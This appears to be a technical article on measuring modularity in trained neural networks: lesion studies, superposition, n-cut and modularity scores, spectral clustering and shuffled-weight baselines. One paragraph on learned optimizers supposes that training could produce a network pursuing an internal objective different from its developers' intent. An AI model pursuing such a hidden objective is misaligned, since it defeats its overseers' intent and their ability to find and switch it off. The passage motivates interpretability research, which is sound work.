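# Measuring Modularity in Trained Neural Networks

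## What a module is in a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training automatically runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers to reduce those errors. Modularity is the degree to which the trained function divides into parts, or modules, that do separate jobs. Neuroscientists have long described the brain in these terms. For example, recognizing faces selectively recruits a patch of cortex called the fusiform face area, and understanding language relies on its own set of regions.

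Anyone with access to a trained network can read every number in it, but the numbers have no labels, and ordinary training doesn't require them to form modules. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a given network has modules, and the answer depends a good deal on how they define a module.

### A small network

A small example network has two inputs, two neurons in the middle and two outputs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ might be the brightness of the left and right halves of an image. Each middle neuron multiplies each input by a weight, a number set by training, and adds the products to get its activation. The two middle neurons form a layer, and their activations h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of a point in a plane with one axis per neuron. The outputs y₁ and y₂ are weighted sums of h₁ and h₂.

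Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each activation. A common choice, the rectifier (ReLU), turns negative values into zero. Larger networks also stack many layers. For convolutional networks, the classic design for images, "neuron" here means one channel, a small filter that the network slides over the whole image.

Suppose the small network has no nonlinear step and must output each brightness separately, so that y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. In a simple solution, one middle neuron copies x₁ to y₁ and the other copies x₂ to y₂. Four of the eight weights are 1 and four are 0, and no nonzero weights connect the two halves of the network.

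A mixed solution works equally well:

- h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2
- y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

The outputs are unchanged, but all eight weights now have the same size, about 0.71. For any grouping of the neurons, the connections between groups are therefore as strong as those within them.

### Built-in and emergent modules

Some networks have modules because a designer put them there. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to do this. The designer can build the modules into the architecture, typically by training independent networks on separate inputs and having each do part of the overall task. Or the designer can add a constraint during training that favours modular solutions, for example by giving the neurons positions in three-dimensional space.

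Emergent modules are parts that form when an ordinary network is trained only to do its task well. They are the main subject here. Networks with built-in modules remain useful as test cases, because the researcher knows where the boundary is and can check whether the parts on either side do different work.

### Three claims under one word

Calling a trained network modular may be a structural claim that its weights fall into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Checking this requires only the weights and a score for how well a given grouping separates them.

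The person may instead be making a functional claim, that the groups do different jobs. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a demanding version of this claim, in which a network is locally specialized to the extent that its work breaks down into sub-tasks that a human can understand, each confined to its own group of neurons. The weights alone are not enough to test this, because someone has to name the sub-tasks and then look at what the groups do.

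The causal claim is stronger still, because it requires that someone could remove or alter one job without disturbing the others. A group of neurons might respond only to faces and still fail this test. Another group might hold the same information, so the network still recognizes faces after the first group is removed. Or so much else might depend on the group that removing it breaks the whole network.

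In the plain network above all three claims hold, which may be why people run them together. They can come apart.

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) shows that a network can have structural modules without functional ones. Its network had two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half and an adjustable number between them. Each half received its own handwritten digit, and the network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves needed to exchange only one bit each, whether their digit was odd, so each half could have recognized its own digit and ignored everything else about the other.

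The experiment measured structure with Q, a standard score that for two equal halves runs from 0 (everything connects to everything) to 0.5 (no connections between the halves), and measured specialization in three ways. At Q = 0.35 there was little or no specialization, although by the paper's formula only about 18 per cent of the possible connections between the halves were present. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remain. The network was tiny and its designers chose its structure, so the experiment doesn't show how often structure and specialization fail to match in ordinary networks. It does show that a fairly high Q is not enough to infer specialization.

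The mixed network is modular in function but not in structure. Setting h₁ to zero makes both outputs wrong, since y₁ becomes (x₁ − x₂)/2 and y₂ becomes (x₂ − x₁)/2. Setting h₂ to zero also makes both wrong. But the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between the two axes equals x₁, so removing it sets y₁ to zero and leaves y₂ correct. The two computations are fully separate, but each occupies a direction in the plane rather than a neuron. One or more such directions span a subspace. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, make the general point that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron and leave each in its own subspace.

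Swapping the plain network for the mixed one leaves the output unchanged only because the layer has no nonlinear step. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a purely linear layer, one can scramble the axes and unscramble them in the next set of weights without changing the model's output. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons' axes and may encourage features to line up with them. The researchers have found that features sometimes line up this way, but rarely in large language models.

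### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if it supports the behaviour when the rest of the network is removed. A part can have one property without the other. For example, when two parts each hold everything a task needs, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

To test whether a part is necessary, researchers disable it, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measure the damage. This is called a lesion or ablation. Testing whether a part is sufficient is easier to get wrong. Béna and Goodman considered testing whether one half of their network could recognize a digit by retraining the connections from that half to the output. But accuracy was excellent even when the half's recurrent weights were random and untrained, so the test could not show what training had done. To get a meaningful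 measure, they had to force the signal through a bottleneck of five neurons, which could carry the digit's identity but little else about the image.

Another common experiment copies a part's activations from a run on one input into a run on a different input. If the output changes to match that of the first run, altering the part is sufficient to alter the behaviour. As He and colleagues point out, this does not show that the part is necessary, since the network might produce the same behaviour in other ways.

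### Double dissociation

The standard evidence for separate parts comes from the study of brain damage. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces it to a 1955 paper by the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, that doesn't show that the temporal lobes have no part in touch, because both abilities might depend on the same tissue, with sight more easily impaired. Ruling this out requires other patients, with damage elsewhere, whose touch is impaired but whose sight is spared. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

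Two memory patients became a classic example. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobe on both sides of HM's brain, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, though he could still repeat back six digits. This fit the dominant theory of the 1960s, which held that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory. On that theory, HM had lost only the later stage. But KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague, the psychologist Tim Shallice, about the case, he said it was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases shifted opinion towards the view that there is a second route into long-term memory.

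The definition applies directly to a trained network: disabling part A harms task A but not task B, while disabling part B does the reverse.

The inference from a double dissociation to separate modules can fail in known ways. Suppose a single system serves two tasks. As damage increases, performance on the first task holds up and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might score 95 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a severely damaged patient might score 10 and 30. Each patient does better on a different task, which looks like a double dissociation, but there is only one system and the mildly damaged patient is better at both tasks. Shallice therefore also required each patient to outperform the other on one task. Even this is not conclusive, because two components that both tasks use can produce the full pattern if each task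 relies more on a different one. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate modules as the best available explanation, but never by deduction.

Lesions in artificial networks avoid some of these problems. A neuropsychologist who compares two patients has to assume that their brains were organized alike before the injury, and that the injury did not reorganize what was left. A researcher can lesion two copies of the same network and leave all the other weights unchanged. The remaining parts may still compensate, and He and colleagues list this self-repair among the reasons an intervention on a component can fail to have the expected effect.

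In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings and found a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although the network had no structurally separable components. He also found that lesions of the same size could differ in their effects, so conclusions should not rest heavily on any single lesion. Other modellers dispute that a fully distributed network can produce a valid double dissociation.

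### Why selective responses are weaker evidence

Lesion experiments take some care, so many studies rely on selectivity, which is easier to measure. A neuron is selective if it responds more strongly during one task than during another, and these studies treat a group of neurons selective for the same task as a sign of a module. This evidence is only correlational, because a neuron may be active during a task without contributing to it, or may contribute to several tasks while its activity varies most in one.

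Saha and colleagues examined both kinds of evidence together. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, on eleven tasks from cognitive neuroscience. They then compared two tasks that have nothing in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. They measured double dissociation with an index that accounts for both selective and collateral damage.

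In networks with the softplus function, a smooth approximation of the rectifier, 74 per cent of neurons specialized in one of the two tasks. Disabling each task's neurons gave a clear double dissociation, with an index of 0.59. In networks with the tanh function, which keeps activations between −1 and 1, 30 per cent of neurons still counted as specialized by the same criterion. But disabling one task's neurons impaired the other task so much that the index was 0.00. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08.

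Looking only at neurons can also mislead in the opposite direction, by missing a separation that exists. Learning a new set of axes for the tanh network's activations, and disabling subspaces instead of neurons, raised the index to 0.47. The new axes have far more freedom than any assignment of neurons, so some improvement is unsurprising, but the effect was tested by ablation on held-out data. These scores do not measure how the weights cluster.

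### Superposition

Neurons can also end up with mixed roles because a layer has too few of them. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for a layer that represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input, such as the colour red or the presence of a dog's snout. The researchers trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together, and the nonlinear step can filter out small errors. A layer with many neurons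 has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles, so it could represent many more features than it has neurons.

This matters for any method that assigns each neuron to exactly one group, since a neuron that serves several unrelated features could belong to several groups. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that mixed neurons are not proof of superposition. In the mixed network above, both middle neurons respond to both inputs, even though there are only two features and each could have its own neuron. Superposition also does not settle whether a network is modular. It describes how features share space, and Saha and colleagues treat whether one computation can fail while another survives as a separate question.

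### Learned optimizers

Modularity matters for AI safety partly because training might produce a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which is a trained network, or part of one, that itself searches for actions or outputs that score well on some internal objective. A chess program that tries out moves and keeps the best is an optimizer that people wrote, whereas a learned optimizer would arise from training, and its objective might differ from the one its developers intended. If the search took place in one part of the network, researchers could hope to find that part, study it and perhaps switch it off. The part would have to be causally separable, meaning that disabling it would stop the search without impairing the network's other abilities. If the neurons that carried out the search also served everything else, no partition of the neurons would isolate it, though it might still occupy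 a subspace that someone could find and remove.

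## Scoring a partition of the weight graph

To check whether a network's weights fall into separate groups, researchers first turn the network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) make each neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers get an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. Neurons in the same layer have no edge between them. The graph leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums, and any neuron whose weights are all zero.

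In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights, rather than a single number, connects one channel to the next. Filan and colleagues use the sum of the absolute values in the grid (its L1 norm) as the strength of the edge. They got similar results with the square root of the sum of squares. Many of these networks also use batch normalization, which divides each channel's activations by their standard deviation and multiplies them by a learned factor. Both numbers affect how strongly one channel drives the next, so the researchers apply them to the edge strengths.

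This conversion loses information. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and their weights to an output neuron are 0.5 and −0.5. Together they contribute nothing to that output, but the graph has two edges of strength 0.5.

### Three scores

A partition assigns every neuron to exactly one group. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group is the sum of its neurons' degrees. An edge inside a group therefore counts twice towards the group's volume, once for each end. Three scores are in common use:

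- **Normalized cut (n-cut):** for each group, divide the strength of the edges that leave it by its volume, then add up the results. Low values mean separable groups.
- **Modularity score (Q):** for each group, take the share of all edge strength that lies inside it and subtract the share expected by chance, which is the square of the group's share of the total volume. Then add up the results. High values mean separable groups.
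- **Clusterability fraction (C):** divide the squared weights inside groups by all the squared weights. High values mean separable groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, define C for a single weight matrix, with each group of input neurons matched to a group of output neurons.

A small example network has neurons a₁ and a₂ in its first layer and b₁ and b₂ in its second. The matched weights, a₁ to b₁ and a₂ to b₂, are 0.9. The crossed weights, a₁ to b₂ and a₂ to b₁, are 0.1, so every neuron has degree 1. The partition to score is {a₁, b₁} and {a₂, b₂}.

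Each group has a volume of 2, and the two crossed edges that leave it have a total strength of 0.2. The n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. Edges inside groups have 1.8 of the total strength of 2, a share of 0.9. Each group has half the volume, so the share expected by chance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The squared weights inside groups add up to 1.62, out of 1.64 for all weights, so C is about 0.99.

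If all four weights are 0.5 instead, the degrees stay the same, but half of each group's volume now comes from edges that leave the group. The n-cut is 1.0, Q is 0 and C is 0.5.

Filan and colleagues give a more intuitive interpretation of the n-cut. Suppose we pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to it with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The probability that this edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by k, which is 0.1 in the matched network and 0.5 in the uniform network. The n-cut therefore depends on the number of groups. If all weights are equal and each layer splits evenly into k groups, the n-cut is k − 1, which is 1 for two groups and 11 for twelve. Comparing two networks by n-cut therefore requires the same k for both. Filan and colleagues mostly used twelve.

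Q's second term subtracts the share of edge weight expected within groups by chance. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) explain in *Clustering units in neural networks* that without this term, putting every neuron into one group would always score highest. Because of the subtraction, a group scores above zero only if its neurons connect to one another more than their degrees predict. Researchers can therefore compare partitions with different numbers of groups, and Lange and colleagues let the search choose the number. For k equal groups, the highest possible Q is 1 − 1/k. The expectation is a rough fit for layered networks because it allows for edges between any two neurons, including those in the same layer.

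When all groups have the same volume, Q = 1 − 1/k − (n-cut)/k, so the two scores rank such partitions identically. They can disagree when the volumes differ.

C differs from both because it squares the weights. In the matched network, the crossed edges hold 10 per cent of the edge strength but only about 1 per cent of the squared weight. A network with many weak connections between its groups can therefore have a high C and a mediocre n-cut. Golechha and colleagues chose squares partly so that a large weight between groups would be penalized much more than a small one. The value of C expected by chance is about 1/k.

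### Finding a good partition

Scoring a given partition is easy, but someone has to find the best one. Four neurons can form two groups in only seven ways. A thousand neurons can do so in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, and finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering, which works as follows:

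1. Write the edge strengths as a matrix A, with one row and one column per neuron, and the degrees as a matrix D with the degrees on its diagonal. Compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A). Applied to a list with one number per neuron, this matrix replaces each neuron's number with the difference between that number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
2. Find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
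3. Give each neuron k coordinates, one from each eigenvector.
4. Group the resulting points with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

For the matched network, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The first eigenvector is 1 for every neuron, as it is for any connected graph, so it doesn't separate the neurons. The second is 1 for a₁ and b₁ and −1 for a₂ and b₂, so k-means with two groups returns the matched partition.

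Spectral clustering only approximates the best cut. A partition puts each neuron either in a group or outside it, but spectral clustering solves an easier problem in which each neuron can take any number. It solves that problem exactly, then uses k-means to turn the numbers back into groups. The sum of the k smallest eigenvalues is a lower limit on the n-cut of any partition into k groups. In the matched network this limit is 0 + 0.2, which the matched partition reaches, so no other partition can beat it. In most networks the eigenvectors have many different values, and rounding them with k-means can produce a worse partition than the best one. The result also depends on where k-means starts. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable on large image classifiers, and ran k-means from 100 random starts instead of the usual 10.

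A low n-cut proves that a separable partition exists, because the algorithm found one, but a high n-cut may only mean that the algorithm missed it.

For C, Golechha and colleagues use a version of spectral clustering for a single weight matrix. They divide each entry by the square roots of its row total and its column total, extract the main directions of the result with a singular value decomposition, and run k-means separately on the input and output neurons. Each input group must then be paired with an output group. With four groups in Pythia-70m, a small language model, they report a C of 0.240, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. For any four groups on each side, at least one pairing gives 0.25 or more, so the network allows a higher score than the one reported.

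### Comparing with shuffled weights

A score alone doesn't show whether training organized the weights, because uneven weights can form groups by chance. Researchers therefore compare the network with a null model to see what chance alone would produce. The most common null model randomly shuffles the weights within each layer.

The matched network has two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1, which can fill the four positions in six ways. In two of these, the original network and the one that pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, the strong weights share no neuron and the best n-cut is 0.2. In the other four, both strong weights belong to the same neuron. If that neuron is a₁, then a₂ has a degree of only 0.2, and the best partition puts a₂ in a group by itself. All of a₂'s edge strength leaves its group, so that group contributes 0.2/0.2 = 1. The other group contributes 0.2/3.8, for a total of about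 1.05.

These arrangements also show how spectral clustering can fail to find the best partition. When a₁ has both strong weights, the eigenvalue 1 occurs twice, so the software may return either of two eigenvectors or a mixture of them. With one eigenvector, k-means isolates a₂, which gives the best partition, but with the other it isolates b₁ or b₂, which gives an n-cut of 1.33.

One shuffle in three is as separable as the matched network, so although the network's n-cut is low, there is no evidence that training, rather than luck, put the weights where they are. Filan and colleagues distinguish absolute clusterability, which is higher when the n-cut is lower, from relative clusterability, which is higher the further the n-cut lies below those of shuffled copies. They measure relative clusterability with a p-value, an estimate of how often a shuffled copy would score at least as low, and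 a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the shuffled average. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02.

The distinction matters because making the weights more uneven lowers the n-cut even when the weights have no organization. The best n-cut averages about 0.77 over the six arrangements, compared with 1.0 when all the weights are 0.5. The same thing happens in larger networks. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels, which the networks failed to learn, and then set 90 per cent of the weights to zero. This pruning lowered the n-cut from about 10.3 to 9.3, but shuffled copies of the pruned networks also scored about 9.3.

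For pruned networks, Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights, which preserves the pattern of connections. The trained networks they examined were more clusterable than these copies, and the copies were more clusterable than copies with all the weights shuffled. Both the pattern of connections and the arrangement of weights within it therefore contributed to clusterability. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edges between channels and kept each grid of weights intact.

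The result can also depend on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned networks into four groups, 37 of 40 were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies, but with two groups, none were. The researchers conjecture that their findings hold for any number of groups that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

### Where the scores mislead

The n-cut divides by each group's volume to discourage partitions that split off a few weakly connected neurons. This works when the neurons' few edges lead out of the group, as with a₂ above, but fails when a small group is almost disconnected from the rest of the network.

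Suppose the uniform network, with all weights 0.5, gains two more neurons, a₃ and b₃. The weight between them is 0.01, and each weight connecting them to the other neurons is 0.0001. Separating a₃ and b₃ from the other four neurons gives an n-cut of about 0.02, although those four are as hard to separate from each other as before.

| Network and partition | n-cut | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1, matched groups | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
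| All weights 0.5, matched groups | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| All weights 0.5, plus a nearly disconnected pair as its own group | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The new pair has about half a per cent of the network's volume, but the n-cut counts both groups equally. C is nearly 1 because one group contains almost all the weight. The chance level of 1/k does not account for this, since it assumes groups of similar size. Only Q stays close to zero, because a group with almost all the volume would contain almost all the edge strength by chance.

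Filan and colleagues encountered this problem in some networks they had trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. Small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected, which brought the n-cut near zero. They judged that these scores did not reflect the bulk of the network, and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. Their results for L2 regularization therefore come from a selected set of networks.

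A second problem affects any network that uses ReLU. If a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights are all multiplied by ten, its activation also becomes ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the change. The network still computes the same function, but its weight graph is different.

If we add a third layer to the matched network, c₁ and c₂, connected to b₁ and b₂ by the same pattern of 0.9 and 0.1, the matched partition becomes {a₁, b₁, c₁} and {a₂, b₂, c₂}. Each group has a volume of 4, and the edges between the groups add up to 0.4, so the n-cut is still 0.20. Rescaling b₁ by a factor of ten changes its incoming weights to 9 and 1 and its outgoing weights to 0.09 and 0.01. The edges between the groups now add up to 1.21, and the volumes are 19.39 and 4.81. The n-cut rises to 1.21/19.39 + 1.21/4.81, or about 0.31, and Q falls from 0.40 to about 0.22. C stays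 at 0.99 for both weight matrices, but only because every neuron here has the same proportion of its squared weight inside its group.

Rescaling can also change which partition has the lowest n-cut. Moving c₁ into the other group now gives an n-cut of about 0.30, lower than the matched partition's, although c₁ still gets most of its signal from b₁.

One remedy is to fix a scale for every neuron. Filan and colleagues do this when they train networks with clusterability as part of the objective, since training could otherwise lower the n-cut by rescaling neurons without making the network more modular. After each training step, they rescale every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. This gives the original and rescaled versions of the three-layer example identical weights. For ordinarily trained networks,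 they correct the graphs for batch normalization but do not rescale the neurons this way.

### Testing on functions with known parts

*Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) tests whether groups found in the weights match the real parts of a computation. The researchers trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn a list of bits into another list of bits. They had built these functions from AND and OR gates, so they knew the sub-functions. Some sub-functions were input-separable, meaning that they used different inputs. Others were reused, meaning that several later steps needed their results.

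Ordinary training didn't always produce weights that matched these sub-functions. In one function with four inputs and four outputs, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the last two. The researchers multiplied the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to an output, then added up the products for each input-output pair. Rescaling a neuron doesn't affect these products. If a network had kept the two halves separate, the totals between unrelated inputs and outputs would be clearly smaller than the others. This was true of networks with one hidden layer. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the difference was not statistically significant, although the networks computed the function perfectly.

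Patil and colleagues therefore remove as much of the network as they can before looking for modules. They first estimate how much setting each neuron's activation to zero would change the network's error, remove the neurons with the smallest effect, retrain the network and repeat. When the smaller network can no longer match the original's accuracy, they return to the last version that could and remove fewer neurons at a time, until they can't remove even one. Then they do the same with individual weights, removing the smallest first. Removing neurons first made a difference. When they removed only weights, most trials isolated a pair of reused neurons in one layer, but not three reused neurons in an earlier layer that needed dense connections.

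To find modules, the method first lists which neurons in later layers each neuron can reach through the remaining connections. It groups neurons in the same layer that reach similar sets, then joins groups in adjacent layers if most of the connections out of one and into the other run between them. This step depends on which connections exist, not on their strength, so rescaling doesn't affect it, though rescaling could affect which weights the method removes earlier.

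They choose the number of groups in each layer with a version of Q that uses distances between neurons instead of connection strengths, so that lower is better. This worked when the true number of groups was somewhere between one and the number of neurons, but failed when the whole layer was one group or every neuron was its own group. With one group, the score is always 0. With one neuron per group, the distances within groups are all zero, but the distance expected by chance is positive if any neurons differ, so the score is negative. In one network, four input neurons belonged together because they all fed the same sub-function, but the score was best with four separate groups. In a fully connected layer, all the distances are zero, so the score is zero for any number of groups.

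The researchers added a test for these cases. It compares the number of later neurons that two neurons both reach with the number expected by chance. If the two most similar neurons in a layer share fewer than expected, every neuron becomes its own group. If the layer's two main groups share at least as many as expected, the researchers merge them. When both conditions hold, they choose the grouping with stronger statistical support.

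With this addition, the method usually recovered the sub-functions of four test functions, provided that the network had more layers than the function had levels. But Patil and colleagues chose the method's settings by how well they worked on the same four functions, so this is weak evidence that it would work on others. The method did worse when sub-functions shared more of their inputs or when fewer outputs used them. On a function with five levels, deep enough networks recovered all the sub-functions, while shallower networks separated only those nearest the inputs and merged the rest.

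Many of the apparent failures were correct breakdowns of the same function that needed two to six more connections than the one the researchers had drawn. A function can have several valid breakdowns, and a trained network may learn any of them.

Patil and colleagues also tried two tasks with images of handwritten digits. When a network had to name two digits side by side, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. This shows that the task can be split cleanly, but not that an ordinary network splits it that way, because the method retrains the network every time it removes part of it. In a harder task, the network had to compute three Boolean functions of two digits. The method usually found three modules near the outputs, one for each function, and in deeper networks it also found a module for each digit near the inputs. The neurons in the middle layers, where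 the network would have to turn images into digits and digits into answers, usually ended up in a single group. Patil and colleagues suggest that even their deepest networks may have had too few layers to separate these steps.

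## How modular the weights of trained networks are

Nobody knows in advance the correct partition for a network that classifies photographs or writes text. Researchers can only look for a good partition, score it, and compare the score with those of shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) was an early attempt, though two later papers from the same project have superseded it. The researchers trained multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, to classify small greyscale images. Each network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons between its input and output. They pruned 90 per cent of the weights, divided the neurons into four groups, and compared each network's n-cut with those of 320 shuffled copies.

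All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies. The same was true of seven of the ten trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their copies. These networks classified only about 42 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

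Even the successes were modest. The Fashion-MNIST networks averaged an n-cut of 1.88, compared with 1.99 for their shuffled copies and at least 2.3 for networks with random initial weights. The researchers called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

### Fully connected networks

In 2021, Filan and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve groups instead of four and 50 shuffled copies per network. They trained five MLPs in each condition and measured each one twice, once when it had nearly finished learning and again after gradual pruning had set 90 per cent of its weights to zero. They pruned the networks because pressure to minimize connections may be what makes biological systems modular.

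They also tested three common ways to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, here half of them at a time. L1 regularization penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them close to zero. L2 regularization penalizes their squares.

Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. For the networks trained on MNIST, the averages afterwards were:

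| Training method | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| No regularization | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
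| L2 | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Ordinary training lowered the n-cut only slightly. Pruning lowered it by more than one point, but lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies almost as much, so most of the drop came from having fewer connections. Pruning also widened the gap between the network's n-cut and that of its shuffled copies from 0.14 to 0.30.

Dropout widened the gap much further, to 0.90 after pruning. This goes against the intuition, which *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also discusses, that dropout should make a network harder to divide. Because dropout randomly removes inputs during training, each neuron should spread its weight over many of them.

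L1 regularization produced the strangest results. After pruning, the L1 networks were about as hard to divide as untrained ones, but their shuffled copies were easy to divide. This is probably because L1 leaves only a few sizeable weights, which in the trained network probably connect the same useful neurons. Shuffling scatters these weights, so the copies break into small, nearly disconnected groups, which gives them a low n-cut.

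Before pruning, networks trained with L2 regularization were more clusterable than untrained networks but mostly less clusterable than their own shuffled copies. These results exclude the runs with n-cuts near zero, which Filan and colleagues replaced by retraining.

The results on Fashion-MNIST followed the same pattern. Networks with dropout and pruning were again the most clusterable, at 8.11 compared with 9.13 for their copies.

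### Convolutional networks

The pattern didn't hold for convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues trained small ones, with three layers of 64 channels, on the same two sets of images. Before pruning, only 3 of the 20 networks trained without L1 or L2 regularization had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies. All ten networks trained with L2 regularization did, across both datasets, and on MNIST their n-cut was 8.05, against 10.25 for the copies. After pruning, none of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies, whatever the training method.

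They also trained a larger convolutional network, based on the VGG design, on CIFAR-10. Of 50 networks trained in ten different ways, 10 were more clusterable than all their copies, and 9 of those 10 had both dropout, which is standard for this design, and pruning, which is not. The pruned networks with dropout alone had an average n-cut of 6.34, against 7.98 for their copies. The pruned networks without dropout or any penalty on the weights averaged 8.13, against 3.60 for their copies. Poor learning can't explain the difference this time, because all of these networks classified between 86 and 91 per cent of the test images correctly. Whether a CIFAR-10 network counts as clusterable depends heavily on how it was trained.

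The same researchers then measured six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They left the networks unpruned and compared each one with 100 shuffled copies.

| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
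| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Five of the six networks had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffled copies, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than all but one. This is the most consistent result in the study, and it comes from networks that people actually used. But the differences are small. ResNet-34's n-cut is less than 1 per cent lower than that of its shuffled copies, and it lies more than 50 standard deviations below them only because the copies barely vary.

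Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. The shuffled copies keep that architecture and score almost as low, so very little of the separation comes from training.

### Do parallel sub-tasks create clusters?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they built datasets that should encourage networks to divide computation in this way. In the "halves" datasets, each input is two narrow images side by side. In one version, both images belong to the same class, which the network has to identify. In the other, the two classes are chosen at random, and the network has to output the last digit of the sum of the class numbers. A network could solve this second version by using some neurons for the left image and others for the right, then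 combining the results near the output.

The MNIST results matched the prediction. After pruning, networks that had to add the two digits had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. Networks that saw the same digit twice averaged 8.92, compared with 9.04 for their shuffled copies. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap between networks and their shuffled copies was only slightly larger for the addition task (0.41) than for the same-image task (0.35), and the addition networks had the higher n-cut.

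With twelve groups, however, the n-cut is not very sensitive to a split into two. If a network with equal weights were divided into two unconnected halves of six groups each, the score would be 10 instead of 11. Most of the score comes from connections between groups in the same half, so even a complete separation of the two images might lower the n-cut by only about one point.

A side-by-side layout makes less sense for a convolutional network, which slides the same filters over the whole image. The researchers therefore built "stack" datasets for these networks, with the two images in separate input channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a colour picture. Networks that had to add the two classes were a little more clusterable than networks given two images of the same class. However, only 4 of the 20 addition networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, and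 none of those 4 had been pruned.

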